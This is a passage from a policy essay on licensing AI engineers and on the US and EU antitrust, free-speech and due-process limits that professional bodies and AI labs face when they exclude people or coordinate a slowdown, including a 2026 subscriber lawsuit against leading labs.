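ACM's old objection to licensing software engineers was that the field had no settled body of knowledge to test them on. The legal scholar Bryan Choi has similar doubts about holding AI engineers to a professional standard of care. Sharma replies that doctors prescribe some drugs without fully knowing why they work, and that a profession can begin by prohibiting its worst practices and add detail later. Her reply is only partly convincing, because doctors can at least count which patients recover, whereas nobody yet knows how to measure whether a frontier model would be safe in every situation. An exam in AI safety might also be out of date within a year. The objection applies much less to a duty to report test results completely, since a signatory needs to understand the tests but not what makes AI safe.

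Licensing could also slow useful work, because applicants would need time to qualify and employers would compete for those who had. Sharma accepts that setting up the profession could take years, but argues that licensing companies or models would favour large companies even more. A licensed engineer could leave a large company and show investors a credential. This is plausible for small firms that sell ordinary AI products, but at the frontier the cost of computing keeps newcomers out even if they are licensed. Five signatories would add little to the cost of a large training run, and a revenue threshold like the one in New York's law could spare small companies. Any serious delay would come from a failed test or a refusal to sign, which are the cases the rule is meant to delay.

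Critics of licensing warn that professions use it to keep competitors out. Nearly a third of American workers are in licensed occupations, and cosmetologists need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. Sharma concedes that some of these schemes are hard to defend. She answers that even severe critics accept licensing where customers can't judge the quality of a service, and that antitrust law can restrain a board that abuses its power. The risk of abuse grows with the number of people who need a licence, which is another reason to license a few signatories and exempt the other 395 staff.

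Sharma would hold whoever gives final approval to an AI product responsible for all of it, from the choice of data to the last safety test, even if hundreds of people worked on it. Sharma bases this rule on the American Society of Civil Engineers' response to the 1981 collapse of a hotel walkway in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. The main engineer had verbally approved a change to a part that another engineer was managing, and assumed that the other engineer would catch any mistake. The society rejected this defence and held that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for the whole design.

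That rule stops people from blaming one another, but managers might appoint a junior employee to sign whatever arrives and take the blame if something goes wrong. To prevent this, the law would have to give the signatory access to every test result and the authority to stop the work. The two licensed engineers at NiSource had reviewed the Massachusetts gas project without being in charge of it, and neither prevented the explosions. The signatory would also need staff, since one person can't check the work of 400 people.

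The hardest objection to the board is that medical boards, as Sharma acknowledges, are short of money and often strike the public as slow, secretive and lenient. She proposes generous funding, open proceedings, and a board on which at least half the members don't practise AI engineering. A separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, could enforce the standards, much as the Securities and Exchange Commission does in accounting.

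These measures would help, but independent experts are harder to find in frontier AI than in medicine. A medical board can choose from about a million doctors, most of whom have no stake in the hospital under investigation. Only a few companies train frontier models, and many of the people who know how to do it own shares in one of them. A board could exclude anyone with such shares and recruit from universities, government testing institutes and among former lab employees. It would then depend on the labs for information about their newest models. It would therefore need a legal right to demand documents, which neither ACM nor the American Psychological Association has ever had.

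## Legal limits on excluding people and companies

A statute would give a licensing board like the one Sharma proposes the power to exclude people. Conferences, associations and companies have no such statutory power, so someone they exclude may be able to sue. In the United States, the main risk comes from antitrust law, which protects competition and has no general exception for good motives.

### Why competitors may not shut someone out together

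Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade. One company can usually choose whom it hires or supplies, because anyone it refuses can go to a rival. If the rivals have agreed to refuse them as well, they may have nowhere to go, and the group can use its power to destroy a competitor. A business that loses money through an illegal agreement can sue for three times its loss.

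A good cause may not make a boycott legal. In the 1930s, American dress designers were angry that other manufacturers were copying their dresses. Their guild refused to supply shops that sold copies, sent inspectors to look for copies and set up tribunals to hear disputes. The scheme met most of the conditions for deterrence, with a shared norm, a way to detect breaches and a costly penalty. In Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC (1941), the Supreme Court struck it down and said it would have been illegal even if every state had outlawed copying.

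Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, which means the companies can't defend them as reasonable. Judges assess most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs their effects. The plaintiff has to show that the agreement harms competition in some market. The defendants can answer that it also helps competition, for example by giving customers better information, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive rule would have brought the same benefit.

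A boycott can fall under either standard. In Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery (1985), a buying cooperative for office suppliers had expelled a member without a hearing. The Supreme Court held that the expulsion was automatically illegal only if the cooperative had market power or controlled something its competitors needed.

### What courts have said about professions and safety

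The most important case for AI is National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would tempt engineers to do inferior work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. The Court called the society's argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", but left room for ethical rules that promote fair competition, such as rules against deceiving clients.

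In *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, a paper for the Institute for Law & AI, O'Keefe (2021) points out that the society's defence closely resembles the case for slowing AI, which is that competition leads labs to spend too little on safety.

American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel (1982) concerned volunteers who misused a safety code. The society, ASME, writes a widely used boiler code. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low, and Hydrolevel had started selling a rival version. A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman planned a question for the company to send to ASME. The chairman then drafted the official answer, which implied that Hydrolevel's device was unsafe, and McDonnell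 & Miller's salespeople used it to discourage customers from buying the device. The Supreme Court held ASME liable because the volunteers had appeared to speak for it, even though ASME had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it.

AI societies run the same risk with their volunteers. If a lab's employee used a seat on an ethics committee to condemn a rival's method, the society might have to pay for the damage.

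In Wilk v. American Medical Association, chiropractors challenged a boycott by doctors. Under the AMA's code, members were not to associate professionally with anyone whose methods lacked a scientific basis, and the AMA applied this to chiropractors. In 1983 a federal appeals court held that concern for patients was enough to bring the boycott under the rule of reason. It ordered a new trial, at which the AMA could defend itself by proving that its concern was genuine and reasonable, that this concern was its main motive, and that nothing less restrictive would have worked. The AMA lost that trial in 1987 and its appeal in 1990. It had not shown that a campaign to educate the public would have failed.

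Even a public licensing board can break antitrust law. Dentists held six of the eight seats on North Carolina's dental board, which sent at least 47 letters ordering non-dentists to stop whitening teeth, a service many dentists also sold. In North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC (2015), the Supreme Court held that a board controlled by people active in the market it regulates shares the state's immunity from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it. A state board run by employees of frontier labs would need the same supervision to share that immunity.

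### When a ban on building unsafe AI might survive

O'Keefe considers a professional body whose code of ethics forbids members to build unsafe AI. A court might judge such a rule under the rule of reason if it came from a professional body, did not directly set prices or levels of output, and corrected a market failure, such as customers' inability to judge what they are buying.

The last condition comes largely from California Dental Association v. FTC (1999). The Supreme Court refused to find a dental association's advertising limits illegal without a full analysis, because patients find it hard to check what dentists promise. Customers of an AI company are in a similar position, since they know far less about a model's safety than the company's engineers do.

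But the benefits have to go to the customers. O'Keefe notes that the risk unsafe AI poses to the rest of the public doesn't count as the relevant market failure. This gap is serious because if a model helped someone start an epidemic, most of the victims would never have bought anything from its developer. The association would have to defend its rule as consumer protection and leave out its main reason for adopting it.

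O'Keefe claims only that there is a respectable argument for the rule of reason, and doesn't predict that the ban would survive it. The paper compares the ban to the medical rule in the 1983 Wilk decision, but the AMA's later defeat makes that precedent less encouraging. A better precedent comes from engineering ethics, where the National Society of Professional Engineers has advised that a computer engineer may not write software that understates a power plant's pollution. O'Keefe knew of only one antitrust challenge to an engineering ethics rule, the 1978 case. A ban on hiding the results of safety tests would closely resemble the society's pollution ruling. It would also be the kind of rule against deception that the Supreme Court left room for in 1978.

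How a body adopts its rule also affects whether the rule is legal. Allied Tube v. Indian Head (1988) arose after makers of steel conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting to keep plastic conduit out of its electrical code. The Supreme Court said that private safety standards can help competition if they rest on objective expert judgement and the procedure prevents bias by members with a financial interest in excluding a product. For AI, that would mean keeping people with shares in a frontier lab off the committee that sets the rule.

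### Three ways to shut out an AI researcher

| Act | Likely treatment | What would increase the risk |
|---|---|---|
| A conference refuses a class of papers | Rule of reason, if antitrust law applies at all | Organisers from one lab target a rival's methods, or the main conferences act together |
| An association expels members who build a specified kind of system | Rule of reason | People can't get work without membership |
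| Several labs agree not to hire those people | Probably illegal per se | Little could make it worse |

The conference faces the least legal risk. Choosing what to publish is an editorial decision, which the First Amendment generally protects, and a rejected author can submit the paper elsewhere. The First Amendment's protection has limits when competitors act together. In Associated Press v. United States (1945), the Supreme Court held that press freedom did not entitle newspapers to keep their competitors out of a shared news service.

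The labs' agreement carries the most legal risk. In 2010 the Justice Department sued Google, Apple and four other companies for agreeing not to approach one another's employees with job offers. They settled, and four of them later paid $415 million to end a class action by employees. Those agreements still let people apply for jobs, so an agreement not to hire someone at all would be harsher. Each lab could lawfully decide on its own not to employ someone who had hidden test results, but it would have to be careful about discussing the decision with other labs.

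The legal risk therefore tends to rise with the deterrent effect, because a plaintiff would cite a large loss that people can't recover elsewhere as harm to competition. Most members expelled from ACM can keep their jobs, so expulsion is fairly safe legally but also a weak threat.

A boycott like the one against KAIST is probably legal, because the professors did not stand to gain business from it. In NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware (1982), the Supreme Court protected a civil rights boycott of white-owned shops. But in FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association (1990), it ruled against lawyers who refused to represent poor defendants until the government raised lawyers' fees, even though higher fees might have improved the clients' defence.

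### The lawsuit over an AI slowdown

In September 2026, a group of customers sued the leading AI companies for agreeing to slow down. Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, had proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with it the same day.

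Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California on behalf of all paying subscribers (Buist v. Anthropic). They want triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement. They argue that subscribers pay partly for continuing improvements, so if the improvements slow down and the price stays the same, subscribers are overpaying (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*).

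The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and press reports. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they treat even the companies' legal caution as evidence. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one, and OpenAI's policy chief then said that its work with the other two labs, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had begun weeks earlier. The plaintiffs argue that asking for a waiver proves the companies knew the legal risk and that going ahead without one proves intent.

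The suit has obvious weaknesses. Executives who endorse the same goal in public have not necessarily agreed on what each company will do. Antitrust law also generally lets competitors lobby together for legislation, and the plaintiffs say they don't object to that. They concede that any slowdown has not yet affected the products on sale, which makes it hard to prove that anyone overpaid. But if they prove an agreement to slow down, the 1978 engineers' case would make it hard for the companies to defend it on grounds of public safety.

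No court had tested these claims by 3 October, when the companies had received the complaint but not yet responded. Their responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the court scheduled its first case conference for 23 December.

The case could discourage professional norms whatever its outcome. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement about competitive pressure, apparently *Pacing the Frontier*, that executives of three labs had signed. Exclusion depends on people knowing that others share a norm, and the plaintiffs are using a public declaration of shared concern as evidence of a conspiracy.

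### Should Congress grant an exemption?

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Amodei's essay said the government would not have to take part in the labs' talks but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports a larger request, in which AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

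Officials have been hostile to an antitrust exemption for AI companies. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at once, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse".

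Most of the antitrust experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many would welcome official guidance. One warned that industries have long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another said that, under the 1978 engineers' case, agencies and courts arguably may not weigh safety against competition at all. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge their plan. Such a letter would help, but it wouldn't stop private plaintiffs like the four subscribers from suing.

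*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller) argues that labs have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over an antitrust waiver suggests. Under one existing law, companies that notify the government of a joint research venture are judged under the rule of reason and face single rather than triple damages. The Justice Department and the FTC are also rewriting their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

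A statute ordering every lab to slow down would avoid most of the problem, because the labs would be obeying the law and would not need to agree with one another. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that includes audits, evaluators based in the labs, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

### How European law treats professional rules

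European Union law gives professional bodies more room to defend their rules as serving the public interest. In Wouters (2002), the EU's Court of Justice upheld a Dutch bar rule that forbade lawyers to form partnerships with accountants. The rule restricted competition, but the court found that the bar could reasonably consider it necessary for the proper practice of law. In Meca-Medina (2006), the court applied the same reasoning to two swimmers suspended for doping, and added that penalties must be proportionate.

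A European body that expelled members for building dangerous AI could therefore openly cite the danger to the public in its defence, which an American body would struggle to do. The European body would still have to show that its rule went no further than necessary. In 2023 the court made clear that this defence doesn't cover rules whose object is to restrict competition, and ruled against the International Skating Union for threatening skaters with bans if they entered unauthorised events. An agreement among labs not to hire certain people might fail for the same reason.

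### Punishing what professionals say

The First Amendment limits what American governments can do, including state licensing boards. A private association may expel a member for an opinion, but a licensing board has less freedom to revoke a licence for the same reason.

The Supreme Court has recently strengthened this protection. Colorado forbids licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. In Chiles v. Salazar (2026), the court held that, for treatment that consists only of talking, the ban regulates speech based on viewpoint, and that the lower courts had reviewed it too leniently. The decision makes it harder for boards to treat speech as professional conduct, including in cases about medical misinformation.

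The same limit applies to engineering boards. Oregon's board fined Mats Järlström $500 after he criticised the timing of traffic lights and described himself as an engineer without holding a licence. In 2018 a federal court ruled that the state could not stop him from calling himself an engineer.

An AI board would face similar trouble if it punished a researcher for arguing that the risks are exaggerated. It would have a much stronger legal case if it punished someone for starting a training run without a required test, because that is conduct, not speech. Signing a false record of test results involves speech, but governments can punish false statements in legally required records.

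Published research is the hardest to restrict legally. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects AI algorithms but not a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. They expect courts to accept requiring government approval to release models more readily than banning the publication of research. A ban imposed before publication would be a "prior restraint", which the government could justify only by proving a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. In 1996, for example, a federal court ruled that the government could not require Daniel Bernstein to obtain a licence before publishing an encryption program. The case never reached the Supreme Court, so First Amendment protection for software remains unsettled.

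### Fair hearings and defamation

Before a state board takes away a licence, it must give the holder notice, a hearing and an unbiased judge. In Gibson v. Berryhill (1973), Alabama's optometry board had brought charges against optometrists who worked for a chain. The board members were all in independent practice and could expect more customers if the chain's optometrists lost their licences. The Supreme Court agreed that this financial interest disqualified the board. An AI board likewise could not let one lab's shareholders judge a rival's engineers.

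Private associations have more freedom to exclude people, particularly those who can earn a living without membership. The American Association of Neurological Surgeons suspended Donald Austin for six months over his testimony against another surgeon in a malpractice case. Austin sued, and in 2001 a federal appeals court ruled for the association, partly because he did not need membership to work as a surgeon. California's courts require a fair procedure when an association controls access to something economically important. So a society whose membership became essential for AI work would need to run fairer hearings.

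An excluded person can also sue for defamation. Truth is a defence, but the accuser may need to produce the evidence in court. In 2023 the Harvard professor Francesca Gino sued Harvard and three academics who write the blog *Data Colada* for $25 million, after the blog published evidence that some of her papers contained falsified data. A judge dismissed the defamation claims in 2024, partly because the bloggers had set out their evidence for readers to assess. The bloggers needed donations to pay their lawyers.

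Critics of a frontier lab would find it hard to do the same when the evidence is a company secret. An association could reduce the risk by keeping its penalties confidential, as ACM often does, but then other members would learn little from them.

### The immunity Congress gave to medical peer review

Congress has faced this problem in medicine. In the early 1980s a surgeon named Timothy Patrick sued doctors in Astoria, Oregon. He had declined to join their clinic and opened a competing practice, and they later took part in a hospital review that threatened to end his right to treat patients there. A jury found that they had acted to eliminate a competitor, and a court tripled its antitrust award to almost $2 million. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict in Patrick v. Burget (1988). Many doctors feared that honest reviewers would also face ruinous lawsuits.

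Congress responded while that case was still under way, in the 1986 law that led to the National Practitioner Data Bank. The law protects reviewers from most claims for damages if they

- reasonably believe that they are improving the quality of care
- make a reasonable effort to find out the facts
- give the doctor notice and a fair hearing
- reasonably believe that the facts justify the penalty.

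Courts presume that the reviewers met these conditions unless the doctor proves otherwise. People who give information to a review are also protected unless they know the information is false. But a hospital that repeatedly fails to report serious penalties to the data bank can lose its immunity for three years.

A similar law for AI could protect both an independent panel that examined whether an engineer had hidden test results and the colleagues who reported the engineer. Congress could make a lab's protection depend on handing over its records. The law would have to state that preventing harm to the public is a legitimate purpose, because the 1978 engineers' case leaves that in doubt.

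Immunity also protects reviewers who make mistakes. A Texas hospital restricted and then suspended the cardiologist Lawrence Poliner in 1998, and a jury awarded him $366 million. In 2008 an appeals court threw out the entire award. It held that the 1986 law protects reviewers who acted reasonably on what they knew, even if their conclusion was wrong.
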